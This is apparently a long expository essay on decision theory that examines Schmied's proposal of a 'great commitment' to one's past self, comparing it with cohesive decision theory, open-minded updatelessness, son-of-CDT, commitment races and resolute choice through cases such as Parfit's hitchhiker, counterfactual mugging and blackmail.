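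A real past self would also have considered con men. One commenter posed as Omega and asked every reader for $100, and another replied, "I don't believe you." If con men always claim that the coin landed tails, a policy of paying everyone who tells this story is worthwhile only if at least about 2% of the people who might offer such a game are honest. Most people would estimate a far lower percentage, so their past selves would have committed to keeping their money. The person in the thought experiment avoids this problem because they know Omega is honest, but they had to learn that too.

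### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, had already stated a precise rule of this kind. Under his cohesive decision theory, an agent performs the act she would have bound herself to if she could have. He offered it mainly as a counterexample in an argument about binding and discussed it mostly in a footnote. Schmied calls the theory the closest academic relative of FDT and admires the footnote as an early discussion of updatelessness.

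Meacham starts from strategies. A comprehensive strategy *S* assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, and a decision problem consists of her credences (how strongly she believes things), her utilities (how much she values things) and the acts open to her. She scores each strategy by its cohesive expected utility:

CoEU(*S*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *S*) × *iu*(*w*)

The sum runs over every way *w* that the world might be. *ic*(*w* : *S*) is her initial credence in *w* on the supposition that she follows *S*, and *iu*(*w*) is the utility she initially gave to *w*. The supposition can be causal or evidential, so the theory has a causal and an evidential version. She then does whatever the best strategy assigns to her current problem.

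Meacham's rule doesn't require the agent to have willpower or foresight, or ever to have made a commitment. The main difference from Schmied's proposal is that Schmied's relies on a real commitment. The other difference is that Meacham offers his rule as an account of what the agent ought rationally to do, which Schmied thinks makes it harder to accept.

In the footnote, Meacham considers what "initial credences" could mean. They might be the first credences the agent ever had, but he finds this arbitrary, since he sees no more reason to use her first than her last. He prefers ur-priors, the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence at all. A third reading, which he credits to Dennis Whitcomb, uses the initial credences of an ideal person in her situation.

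The second and third readings solve a technical problem, but they fit badly with loyalty to a past self, because nobody has ever been without evidence. A hitchhiker can feel that they owe something to the person they were last month, but it is much less clear why they should feel attached to probabilities that nobody ever held.

Meacham also gives a version that uses the agent's current utilities:

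CoEU₂(*S*) = Σ *cr*(*ic*) Σ *ic*(*w* : *S*) × *u*(*w*)

Here *u* stands for what she values now. Because she may not know her initial credences, she averages over what they might have been, weighting each possibility by *cr*(*ic*), her current credence in it.

The two formulas can give different answers when a person's values change. Elsewhere in the paper, Meacham imagines someone who at first cares only about the happiness of sentient beings and later cares only about money. She should go on promoting happiness under the first formula and collect money under the second. Schmied's phrase "loyal to your past self" suggests the first answer. But he also describes the great commitment as doing whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to, which doesn't settle whose idea of "good" counts. This would matter a good deal to someone who committed at twenty and faces the choice at fifty,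 though it rarely matters for a payment of $100.

Another version, in the footnote, extends the idea beyond loyalty to one's past self. It assigns a strategy to every possible agent, so that different people coordinate with one another the way one person's earlier and later selves do.

Several people asked Meacham why anyone should do what seems reasonable by their initial credences instead of their current ones. He answers that the objection is circular if "reasonable" simply means maximising expected utility by one's current credences. If it means something else, he says people should judge cohesive decision theory by whether its advice seems right. He admits that some of it doesn't. In one example, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The theory tells her to go, because the strategy "go to the bar and don't drink" scores higher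 than "stay at home".

Someone working out what the great commitment requires could make the same mistake by listing "go and stay sober" among the policies at step 2. They can avoid it by listing the commitments they could actually have made and, at step 4, including the chance that they would break each one.

### When the past self missed something

In the cases so far, the past self had thought of the things it was unsure about. But people also run into possibilities that never occurred to them. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask in *Open-minded updatelessness* what an updateless chooser should do then. They are concerned that advanced AI systems might commit themselves before thinking things through, but people face the same problem.

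One example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Alice plays against a predictor who moves first. He swerves if he predicts that she would drive on no matter what he did. She scores 0 if he swerves and she drives on, −1 if he drives on and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. Her best policy against this predictor is always to drive on.

Suppose the predictor might be "crazy" and drive on regardless of his forecast. If Alice gives this a probability of *c*, a policy of always driving on is worth −10*c*, while swerving whenever he drives on is worth −1. So she should commit to driving on only if *c* is below 10%.

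The difficulty arises if Alice never thought of crazy predictors until she saw one coming at her. A closed-minded chooser keeps to the original plan and may die as a result. An open-minded chooser asks what probability she should have given crazy predictors at the vantage point if she had thought of them, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If Alice would have considered the two types equally likely, *c* is 50%, and an open-minded Alice swerves.

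The oncoming car gives Alice the idea that crazy predictors exist, and she gives that idea the weight her past self should have given it. She doesn't treat the car as evidence. If she did, she would conclude that the predictor is very probably crazy, since a normal one would have swerved, and she would be back to updating in the usual way.

This flexibility can make Alice exploitable. A normal predictor who foresees that she will swerve once the idea occurs to her can drive on in order to give her the idea. Macé and colleagues show that a chooser sometimes can't both follow the policy that her improved probabilities favour and be safe from this kind of exploitation, and they would accept the exploitation.

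A blackmailer could use the same trick. In the blackmail example, every threat came from someone who had forecast the victim's response. Suppose instead there is a 2% chance that the blackmailer threatens everyone without forecasting. Refusing then loses $149 on average, while paying still loses only about $99. The past self would have committed to paying if the chance were above about 1%. A blackmailer might therefore mention in the letter that some blackmailers don't forecast responses. A victim who had never thought of this would have to decide, after reading the letter, whether their past self should have put the chance above or below 1%.

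Schmied describes open-minded updatelessness as an attempt to stop people from being stuck with their past self's uninformed precommitments, and thinks it probably doesn't work. Soto is also doubtful, because he thinks the underlying conflict can't be removed. People can respond well to new information and correct their mistakes only if they let their later choices depend on what they learn, but then others may be able to manipulate them by controlling what they learn.

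Soto argues that learning everything first and then deciding which information to use would still leave a person open to exploitation, because that decision would itself depend on what they had learned. If it didn't, the learning would have been useless. The person therefore has to use their prior to decide in advance which information to respond to. If the prior is poor, they are still bound by it. For example, two drivers who each start out confident that the other will give way may both commit to driving on, and then neither has a policy that lets them stop.

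Yudkowsky objected in the comments that this makes updateless choosers sound afraid of information. In his view, they never need to stay ignorant, because learning just means responding to new information as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, but pointed out that what the past self would have wanted still depends on its beliefs, and that no rule works for all beliefs.

The trap is probably less dangerous than it sounds for someone who makes the great commitment as an adult. An adult already knows a good deal about drivers and blackmailers, and the trap matters only if their earlier beliefs about whoever is forecasting their choice were badly wrong.

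Demski gives an example in which following even a correct prior starts to feel like a trap. Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss, which landed tails. If it had landed heads, he would have brought $10,000 every week to a person who would have paid on tails. Judged from before the toss, each week's bargain is worth $4,950, the same as the first. After a hundred weeks the person has handed over $10,000, and by the same calculation they should still pay.

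Demski expects many readers who would pay the first time to feel like fools by then. He considers, without fully endorsing, a requirement that people eventually act as if they had taken any given fact into account, which would let them stop paying at some point. He is more confident that people are still finding out which prior they should use, and so shouldn't treat their current one as final. As of May 2026, LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference page that Demski edits, still described this as an attempt to allow some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

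### Can the details wait?

Schmied deliberately left the great commitment vague, promising that "we can figure out the details later". Some details can wait, such as how accurate a driver will be or how much damage a leak would do. But a person needs to choose the vantage point, and choose between past and present values, in advance. If they leave these choices until Omega asks for $100, they will make them knowing which answer saves the money.

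A perfect predictor would foresee this, but ordinary drivers and lenders can't predict philosophical reasoning that hasn't happened yet. They respond to commitments they can recognise, and they can infer little from a vague one.

Vagueness does no harm when every reasonable way of filling in the details gives the same answer. The hitchhiker, for example, should pay given any vantage point before the driver's forecast, any sensible value for a life, and any driver who forecasts noticeably better than chance. In counterfactual mugging, the answer changes with the vantage point and with guesses about beings like No-mega. Blackmail falls in between. If a leak would cost $5,000, a 1% chance of a blackmailer who doesn't forecast is enough to reverse the answer, but if it would cost $200, that chance would have to be nearly 50%.

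So two sincere people can reach opposite answers. Suppose both have made the great commitment and receive the same blackmail letter. One has always thought there was a 0.5% chance that a blackmailer doesn't forecast, and the other has always thought it was 2%. The first refuses and the second pays, and both have followed the procedure correctly.

People who follow ordinary decision theory also choose differently when their beliefs differ, but sharing evidence tends to bring their choices closer. The two blackmail victims would also agree if they learned which kind of blackmailer had written to them. Both would refuse one who forecasts and pay one who doesn't.

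In counterfactual mugging, two people can agree on every fact about their situation and still disagree about whether to pay, because each is loyal to a different past self. Suppose that one person's past self gave No-mega a 10% chance and the other's gave it 50%. Both people now know for certain that they have met Omega and that the coin came up tails. The first still pays, because their past self expected $4,455 from committing to pay and $1,000 from refusing. The second still refuses, because their past self expected $2,475 from committing to pay and $5,000 from refusing. Nothing more they learn about their situation will make them agree.

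This is less damaging to Schmied than it would be to someone who claimed that rationality requires one particular answer. Two people can be loyal to different past selves, just as they can be loyal to different promises. The more serious worry is that someone whose past self had no opinion about No-mega has to make up a probability on the spot, and nothing in the great commitment stops them from choosing one above 33%.

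People could lose much of their freedom to pick whichever past self gives the least demanding answer if they specified which past self to follow when they made the commitment, for example the one with the knowledge and values they had that day. They would still have to guess at probabilities they had never considered. A past self fixed on that day would also come too late to influence anyone who had already predicted their choice.

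## Predictions made before the commitment

Suppose a predictor studies a lifelong causal decision theorist on Monday. On Tuesday the person makes the great commitment. On Wednesday they face Newcomb's problem, and the predictor has filled the opaque box or left it empty based on what she learned on Monday. She is right 99% of the time, and on Monday she could foresee what the person would commit to on Tuesday.

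By Tuesday, nothing the person does can change what is in the box. If *p* is the probability that it holds the million, a causal decision theorist choosing a commitment on Tuesday compares:

- Commit to taking one box: *p* × $1,000,000
- Commit to taking both: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Suppose a predictor fills the boxes on Monday, before an agent makes any commitment. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the probability *p* that the opaque box is full. So the agent will commit to taking one box from predictors who study them later, but will make an exception for Monday's predictor. She foresaw the exception, so the opaque box is almost certainly empty.

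A follower of FDT, who treats the forecast as varying with the choice, expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so they take one. The fifth premise of Schmied's argument is that anyone who makes the great commitment will choose as FDT recommends. This premise fails here if people choose commitments based on the commitments' effects.

### Son-of-CDT

The person in this example has become what FDT's defenders call son-of-CDT, the agent that a causal decision theorist would turn itself into if it could. The draft *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, on the online reference site Arbital, describes a causal decision theorist who gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am. From then on, it chooses as FDT recommends when others predict its choice from information gained after 7am, and as CDT recommends when their information is older. The time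 of the forecast itself doesn't matter. Omega might make two forecasts at 9am, one from a brain scan taken at 8am and one from a scan taken at 6am. Both scans let him foresee the same altered agent, but that agent takes one box in the first case and both in the second.

The same thing happens with copies. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A causal decision theorist who can change itself before someone copies it will make itself cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. If it can change itself only after being copied, it won't, because it treats the copy's decision as independent of its own. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

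Read literally, the great commitment has no such cutoff. Precommitting on Sunday to taking one box would have been good, so a person who reasons from Sunday's perspective should take one box on Wednesday. But the person decides on Tuesday whether to make this broad commitment. A narrow one, limited to what a commitment made on Tuesday can still affect, earns $1,000 more against Monday's predictor and does just as well against later ones. A causal decision theorist therefore has a reason to make the narrow commitment but not to extend it.

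A commenter on the essay made a similar point about knowledge. They thought the great commitment would make people updateless only about things they learned after making it, since a broader commitment would look worse by the decision theory they held beforehand. This would excuse people from many cases like counterfactual mugging. The commenter found the restriction inelegant but thought it had the advantage of sparing people from choosing as if they controlled whether they exist. For example, it wouldn't require Schwarz's reluctant parent to have the child, since nothing he commits to can affect what his own father did.

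People who compare commitments by the news they bring have less trouble with Monday's predictor. On Tuesday they don't know what is in the box, and committing to take only that box would be good news about its contents. This is a strong reason to combine the great commitment with EDT, as Schmied suggests. But the advantage lasts only until people learn what the predictor forecast, for example by receiving a blackmail letter.

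Soares and Fallenstein give a blackmail case that depends on old information. A researcher has a copy of an AI agent's original source code and can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. Only a $100 million payment from the agent can stop the virus. The researcher will release it only once confident that the agent will pay. The agent knows all this and can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides.

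A causal decision theorist would not rewrite itself to refuse, although that looks like the obvious defence. The researcher forecasts from the agent's original code, so the agent treats the forecast as independent of anything it does now. If the researcher expects payment, having to refuse would cost the agent an extra $50 million. The agent therefore leaves itself unchanged, and the researcher foresees this and releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the agent might even pay $49 million to stop someone from making it refuse.

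An updateless causal decision theorist chooses a whole policy in advance but would still pay this researcher, because they hold the forecast fixed when comparing policies. This complicates Schmied's division between commitment theory and decision theory, because someone who wants to refuse a blackmailer who studied them on Monday needs both updateless choice and a non-causal way of comparing policies.

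### Races to commit first

Yudkowsky raised this problem in the comments on Schmied's newsletter. He wrote that a causal decision theorist who makes a grand commitment turns into son-of-CDT, which isn't the same as FDT and "loses all precommitment races".

In a commitment race, each side tries to commit before the other does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who choose entirely by expected consequences will want to commit as soon as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. Macé and colleagues quote Kokotajlo's example of a game of Chicken, which the first driver to throw out their steering wheel wins. The pressure to be first can make agents commit before they have learned and thought enough.

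Son-of-CDT is at a disadvantage against anyone who studied it before it changed. Suppose two people split $10 in an ultimatum game on Wednesday, and the proposer studied the responder on Monday. If the responder treats everything that follows from Monday's study as settled, they will accept $1, and a proposer who foresees this will offer $1. A responder who follows FDT would refuse $1, so a proposer who foresaw that would offer more. According to Arbital, a follower of FDT or a similar theory should get $9 from a causal decision theorist in either role, if each knows exactly how the other reasons.

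Two FDT agents can still end up with nothing if both commit to getting $9. Arbital suggests that a responder who considers $5 fair should accept lower offers only some of the time. For example, they might accept $4 with 83% probability. The proposer would then average $4.98 (83% of $6), slightly less than they would get by offering $5. Nobody has derived this rule from first principles, and it requires some prior idea of what is fair.

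### Who could have predicted the difference?

Schmied answered Yudkowsky by quoting a footnote from his essay. He thinks people face essentially no son-of-CDT problem, because nobody was predicting them closely enough before they made the great commitment. A predictor would have had to foresee whether they would make the great commitment or adopt FDT, which he finds hard to imagine because the two are so similar.

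This reply doesn't require people to be unpredictable in general. Suppose a lender offers someone a favour worth $1,200 to them, trusting them to pay $1,000 for it later. A person with the broad commitment pays whenever the lender trusts them, and gains $200. A person with the narrow commitment keeps the money if the lender's trust rests on what she learned before they committed, and gains $1,200. The broad commitment is therefore better only if the lender would trust the broad type more than six times as often as the narrow type.

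A lender who goes by someone's record and manner on Monday would trust both types equally often, even if she is good at spotting ordinary cheats. Her forecast doesn't depend on which commitment they go on to make. FDT then gives no special reason to pay her either, so it agrees with the narrow commitment. (Most people would still pay because they had promised to, or to protect their reputation.)

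In Newcomb's problem, the broad commitment is better if it raises the chance of finding the million by more than 0.1 percentage points, so the predictor would need only a very slight ability to tell the types apart. But ordinary people don't meet predictors who offer such terms, so Schmied's reply is convincing for them. He extends it to "likely almost all agents in the universe", which is more doubtful, because anyone with a copy of a program's original code could study it as closely as they liked.

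Schmied at first made one exception for people, which was evidential cooperation in large worlds. This is the idea that a big enough universe contains distant agents who reason much as we do. If we act partly for the sake of their values, that is evidence that they do the same for ours, even though neither side can ever contact the other. Our similarity to them existed long before anyone made the great commitment, so Schmied thought the commitment might come too late to cover it.

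In the comments on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, a reader asked why this case needed special treatment, since it looked like a prisoner's dilemma with an uncertain partner, which an evidential decision theorist could analyse in the usual way. Schmied agreed. He could no longer say how it differed from the twin prisoner's dilemma, concluded that people face no son-of-CDT problem, and said he would rewrite the footnote.

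He was right to withdraw the exception for people who use EDT. A causal decision theorist will treat distant agents like a copy made on Monday and won't cooperate with them, whether or not they have made the great commitment.

Another commenter thought updatelessness could still matter here, because people who set aside everything they have observed would lose their reasons for thinking that their own values are common across the universe, and might give other values more weight. Schmied accepted that this could change what cooperation involves. But he pointed out that these people wouldn't know that the universe was large either, so they would also lose their reason for considering distant agents.

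### An agent with no time to commit

Schmied considers a harder case in a follow-up essay, *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026). An AI agent comes into existence and immediately receives a blackmail threat from a near-perfect predictor, before it can change itself or commit to anything. It has no past self to be loyal to. Schmied grants that everyday precommitment cannot help this agent. Followers of FDT get fewer threats, but that is a reason to adopt FDT before being threatened. He says the same problem arises for a person who already faces a threat and has never thought about the question.

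He thinks only a metaphysical claim, meaning a claim about what is real, could justify refusing. He sees three candidates:

- **Other branches of reality.** The agent is in a branch where it received a threat, but others exist. By refusing, it can make it the case that it receives no threat there.
- **Influence over the past.** There is only one reality, and the agent's refusal makes it the case that the threat never came. The situation it seems to be in turns out to be impossible.
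- **Being an abstract computation.** The agent might be the computation that its decision process carries out, considered as a mathematical object. The output of this computation determines whether the predictor makes a threat in the physical world.

Schmied accepts something like these claims himself, but he complains that defenders of FDT rely on them without saying so and then argue with their critics about what "rational" means or who gets more utility.

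A less exotic defence is that the agent might be a simulation the predictor is running to make his forecast, in which case its refusal would prevent the real threat. Schmied excludes this because FDT can recommend refusing even when a predictor is right only 60% of the time, and such a predictor needn't simulate anyone in detail. In *notes on can you control the past*, Nate Soares suggests that the predictor may not need that detail, because if he reasons accurately about the result of someone's decision algorithm, he has in the relevant sense run it, even without simulating the whole person. Schmied replies that the threatened agent has a full stream of sensory experience, which the predictor's simplified model lacks, so the agent could think it might be that model only if it doubted that it was having any experience at all.

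Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, agreed in the comments that the presentation of FDT had played down the metaphysics. In his first post on the subject, he suggested assuming either that all mathematical structures exist or that people care directly about what happens in them, in which case the structures needn't physically exist. The second option would let an agent refuse for the sake of other branches without believing that those branches exist. Schmied calls this a formal trick because he doesn't think anyone cares about things they don't at some level believe are real. He gives no evidence for this psychological claim.

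Wei Dai also pointed out a difficulty that arises when Omega's bet depends on a digit of pi. If all possible worlds exist, it makes sense not to disregard the ones we don't observe. But the other outcome of this bet is mathematically impossible, and it seems to make no sense to say that impossible worlds exist too. Schmied suggested that the person might be a computation that is mistaken about the digit, while in the real world the digit is different. Another commenter objected that this works only if we suppose that the person's thinking has gone wrong.

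Other commenters denied that refusing needs any metaphysics. One said that an agent could hold ordinary views about reality and judge acts by whether they belong to the most successful strategy. Schmied asked how refusing could be the most successful strategy for an agent already facing a threat that will be worse off for refusing. The commenter replied that the agent would be modelling how the predictor responds to different strategies, and the predictor certainly exists. This is a coherent way to choose, but it gives an agent that cares only about its own future no reason to choose that way.

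Another commenter compared the other branches to the possible worlds of probability theory, which people use in calculations without believing they exist. CDT also considers acts that, in a deterministic world, the agent was never going to perform. Schmied replied that a causal decision theorist imagines only outcomes it could bring about by its choice, whereas a follower of FDT imagines making its own present situation impossible. He accepted that the difference was one of degree, but thought it was very large.

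A third objection came from poker. The best strategy may tell a player to roll a die and fold on some results, and game theorists would advise following it even in a single game against an alien who then leaves forever. Schmied answered that this advice seems natural only because people usually play poker repeatedly. A better reply is that when the best strategy in a game like poker mixes folding and raising, both have the same expected value against an opponent who is also playing well, so the player loses nothing on average by obeying the die. By contrast, an agent that refuses the blackmailer expects to be worse off than if it had paid.

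A commenter whom Schmied addressed as Vladimir disliked the label "metaphysical" because it lets people dismiss a claim without asking whether it is true. He also corrected the first of the three claims, saying that refusing can't remove a threat from the other branches because there is none in them. In his view, refusing gives those branches more weight and the agent's own branch less. Schmied accepted that he had simplified, but maintained that most people would balk at any version of this, so the two camps should argue about it directly.

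The case of the new agent has a close human parallel. Suppose a victim receives a blackmail letter on Monday, first hears of the great commitment on Tuesday, and has to answer on Wednesday. The blackmailer wants $100, and the leak would cost the victim $5,000. Committing on Tuesday may protect the victim from later threats, but extending the commitment to this one would cost them $4,900 and can't stop a letter that has already come. An ordinary blackmailer couldn't have foreseen what the victim would read on Tuesday or how it would change their reasoning, so his forecast didn't depend on it, and the victim should pay under FDT too. FDT and causal decision theory would recommend different choices only if he had foreseen all of this accurately. In that case, the victim should refuse and accept the leak under FDT, but a causal decision theorist would have had no reason on Tuesday to make a commitment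 that required this.

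## Is it rational to keep the commitment, or only useful to have made it?

Suppose the hitchhiker makes the great commitment at home in January and gets lost in the desert in June. Schmied thinks that making the commitment was a good idea, and that paying at the cash machine in June is correct but irrational. Some philosophers agree that the commitment was a good idea but think that paying is rational too. They accept the principle, which Schmied gives up, that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to perform it when the time comes.

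The answer affects how hard the commitment is to keep, since only a hitchhiker who rejects the principle has to go against their own judgement to pay.

### Bad luck or bad reasoning

One defense of keeping the money is that a hitchhiker left in the desert has been unlucky but has made no mistake. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued this way in 2004 about a case with no predictor, which Meacham retells. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes in two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 a unit to her, the second 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden, a loss of 10 units.

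No single piece can make the difference between a finite and an infinite number. So if Eve thinks that her choice about one piece has no bearing on her other choices, she does better by taking it, whatever else she does. She therefore takes every piece, gaining 1 unit from the apple and losing 10 with the garden, even though she could foresee this outcome. If she had been able to bind herself at the start to taking a hundred pieces and then stopping, she would have kept both the garden and nearly all of the apple.

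Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne find no fault in Eve's reasoning. They think rational people who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations, and that being unable to bind oneself isn't irrational. In their view, people make decisions one at a time, so if each of Eve's decisions is rational, decision theory gives no grounds for criticizing the series. To make this easier to accept, they imagine infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles deciding for Eve. Each adviser decides about one piece and cares only about Eve's interests. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should tell her to take piece 37. The other advisers should reason the same way, and Eve loses the garden although none of them has made a mistake.

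The same defence applies to the hitchhiker. In the desert, they would gladly bind themselves to pay. If they can't, the driver leaves them there, but their reasoning isn't at fault. If they somehow reach the city without having bound themselves, they should keep the money.

The advisers are a poor model of a person in one respect, because a hitchhiker can influence their own later self. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne allow for this by counting people as able to bind themselves if they can form a plan and make themselves into someone who will follow it unreflectively. They say rational people should welcome this ability. The great commitment nearly fits their description of binding, but Schmied's hitchhiker reflects a good deal before paying.

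### Extra options or extra willpower

Meacham points out that "binding" could mean having extra options or having extra willpower. On the first reading, a person has an additional act at every choice for each complete strategy, and performing it takes them straight to wherever that strategy leads. For example, a hitchhiker in the desert might press a button that transfers the $1,000 automatically on arrival, leaving nothing to decide at the cash machine. On the second reading, a person with enough willpower faces the same choices as everyone else but always does what they planned.

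According to Meacham, only extra options can save Eve while she follows standard decision theory. Suppose she has perfect willpower instead. If she plans to do what decision theory recommends at each step, she still takes every piece. If she plans to stop after a hundred pieces and does so, she turns down piece 101, which decision theory recommends taking, so she no longer follows the theory. Likewise, willpower can get the hitchhiker to pay only by making them depart from CDT at the cash machine.

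Commitment theory needs willpower. Before paying, the hitchhiker in Schmied's story works out what they would have committed to, but they can still leave without paying. This is also why a causal decision theorist who accepts the proposal can't describe the payment as rational.

But the two kinds of binding are hard to distinguish. Meacham notes that one could describe a person with an iron will as choosing, when planning, an act that leads directly to the plan's result. Willpower would then be an extra option after all. Making the great commitment in January is something like this, a mental act with effects in June that a causal decision theorist can weigh as they would weigh signing a contract.

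If the attachment became so strong that the hitchhiker were unable to leave, they would have no choice to make in June. Schmied's hitchhiker comes close to this when they say they can't imagine walking away. But someone who had no option except to pay wouldn't show much loyalty by paying. The attachment has to be strong enough for the driver to rely on but still leave the hitchhiker able to betray their past self.

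### Does the inability to bind excuse a theory?

Meacham identifies a general rule behind the defence of Eve and calls it the Binding Principle. A counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for people who can't bind themselves. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had not stated the rule explicitly, but they confirmed to Meacham that it was their view. Under this rule, neither Eve's expulsion nor the hitchhiker's death in the desert is a reason to doubt CDT.

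Meacham first shows that the rule helps EDT more than the causal decision theorists who proposed it might like. Critics of CDT complain that its followers end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. In 2008, Arntzenius answered with a case in which followers of EDT end up poorer. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten baseball games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether they will win it.

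Causal decision theorists ignore the predictor, since she tells them nothing about what their bet would cause. They back the Yankees every time and can expect to gain $7. Evidential decision theorists who hear "you will win" prefer winning $2 to winning $1, and those who hear "you will lose" prefer losing $1 to losing $2. So they back the Red Sox every time and can expect to lose $7.

However, an evidential decision theorist who could bind themselves would commit to betting on the Yankees before the predictor spoke, so under the Binding Principle, their losses don't count against EDT. The principle doesn't excuse causal decision theorists' losses in Newcomb's problem when the predictor made her forecast before they were born, because binding themselves would come too late to affect it. The Binding Principle was meant to protect CDT, but it undermines Arntzenius's own later defence of CDT.

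Meacham then argues that the Binding Principle is false by comparing it with a similar excuse that he finds implausible. A man knows that Death will be waiting for him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and that Death chose the city weeks ago using a very reliable forecast of where the man would go. Whichever city he settles on, he has reason to think Death is there, so CDT favours the other.

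In a longer version of the case, the man starts halfway between the cities and decides again at each step. Either city is an hour away, night falls in five hours, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside. Following CDT, he turns back whenever he becomes more confident about where he is heading. He wanders in the desert for four hours, thirsty and tired, and then hurries to the nearer city.

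Defenders of CDT sometimes reply that the man could decide by tossing a coin that Death can't predict, which would give him a 50% chance of surviving. Meacham thinks a man with such a coin is in a different and much better situation. Knowing everything would help him too, but that doesn't excuse a theory for giving bad advice to people who don't. Meacham says the same about binding. Eve would have been fine if she could have bound herself, but then she would have been in a different situation.

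He accepts a narrower excuse, that it would be unfair to blame a theory for failing to keep an unbound person out of trouble if no theory could. But some theories can. His cohesive decision theory, on which Eve should do what she would have bound herself to do, permits her to stop after finitely many pieces. McClennen's and Gauthier's theories require her to stop if she planned to.

Meacham's argument succeeds against the Binding Principle, since a theory meant to guide people must sometimes guide people who can't bind themselves. It gives less support to the claim that the hitchhiker should pay. A causal decision theorist may find nothing counterintuitive in telling someone who is already safe to keep $1,000, and so may see no need to excuse that advice. Meacham himself says that some form of standard decision theory may still be best overall, since rules like his also have strange consequences.

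### Automatons and robbers

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz holds that someone who has bound themselves makes no later decision. He describes binding as turning the future self into an automaton that carries out a plan without consulting its own information and goals. A rational person might therefore end up taking one box in Newcomb's problem, though nobody could rationally decide to. A hitchhiker who had bound themselves in this way would pay, but the payment would not be a choice, so it would make no sense to ask whether it was a rational one.

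Schwarz is somewhat sympathetic to the idea that an ideally rational person would have this capacity. He attributes the idea to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, but in the passage Meacham quotes, they say that lacking the capacity is no deficiency. On their view, the hitchhiker who can't bind themselves is perfectly rational, whereas Schwarz's suggestion implies that the hitchhiker falls short of the ideal.

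Parfit, after whom the hitchhiker case is named, allowed that people can have good reason to choose irrationally. He called this "rational irrationality", and his best-known example involves a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while, and he tells the robber to go ahead and shoot. The robber can no longer get anything by threatening him, so he has no reason to stay. Taking the drug was rational, even though what the man says and does under its influence is still irrational.

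The example shows that an act doesn't become rational simply because it was rational to make oneself perform it. But someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay can accept this and restrict the principle to people who can still reason. The drug works by destroying the man's ability to weigh reasons, and his ravings are not steps in a plan he is following. The hitchhiker can still weigh reasons at the cash machine, and their policy requires them to pay.

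### Reasons to carry out a plan

In a 1990 book, Edward McClennen set out his view of resolute choice, which holds that it is rational to carry out a plan adopted for good reason even when deviating now looks better. The book distinguishes three ways of dealing with plans one will be tempted to abandon. A myopic chooser in the desert plans to pay, then changes their mind in the city. A sophisticated chooser foresees this, gives up on the plan and looks for a way to bind themselves. A resolute chooser plans to pay and does. If the driver can tell the three apart and they have no way to bind themselves, only the resolute chooser gets a lift.

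McClennen argues that resolute choosers do better by their own standards. If the hitchhiker values their life at $1 million, carrying out the plan leaves them with $999,000 worth of what they want, while the alternative in the desert was death. The earlier self therefore doesn't have to coerce the later one, because both benefit from the arrangement.

A causal decision theorist will reply that death is no longer a possible outcome once the hitchhiker is in the city, where the choice is between $999,000 and $1 million. McClennen has to say that people should compare whole plans even after carrying out part of one, which his critics deny. He observes that resolute people do better. This explains why anyone would want to be resolute, but his critics already accept that.

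David Gauthier reached a similar conclusion by thinking about cooperation. In the 1980s he contrasted people who take every available gain with what he called constrained maximisers, who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return, even when they could gain by cheating. If others can tell to some extent which kind of person they are dealing with, constrained maximisers will get offers that the others don't. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to be a constrained maximiser and that acts which express a rational disposition are rational too, so the hitchhiker should pay.

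By 1994 Gauthier had adopted a stricter test: it is rational to go on with a plan only if one now expects to do better by continuing than one would have done by never adopting it. The hitchhiker who pays passes, because without the plan they would be dead. But someone who committed to refusing blackmail may still be threatened by a predictor who misjudged them. If the blackmailer again wants $100 and the leak would cost $5,000, refusing now costs the victim $5,000, whereas without the commitment they would have paid and lost only $100. By this test, then, it isn't rational to refuse. Paying also fails the test for someone who has lost the coin toss in counterfactual mugging, since without a policy of paying they would have kept their $100.

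The hitchhiker is an unusually easy case for those who say that keeping a commitment is rational, because the hitchhiker's commitment has already saved their life by the time they have to keep it. The blackmail victim has only been unlucky, so a defence based on what the plan has done for the person gives them no reason to keep their commitment. Schmied wants the great commitment to cover both cases.

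Followers of FDT defend both, and unlike McClennen and Gauthier, they don't require the person to have made a plan. As Schwarz summarises their case, whether a pattern of behaviour is rational depends on how good it is for the person who has it. Refusing can then be rational even for an unlucky victim, because refusers as a group do well.

Schwarz's case Newcomb's Revenge is a problem for anyone who judges acts by the dispositions behind them. In it, a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both of the demon's boxes, and Schwarz agrees that followers of FDT would do so. But because they would take only one box in the original problem, they get $1,000, while a person who would have taken both there gets $1,001,000.

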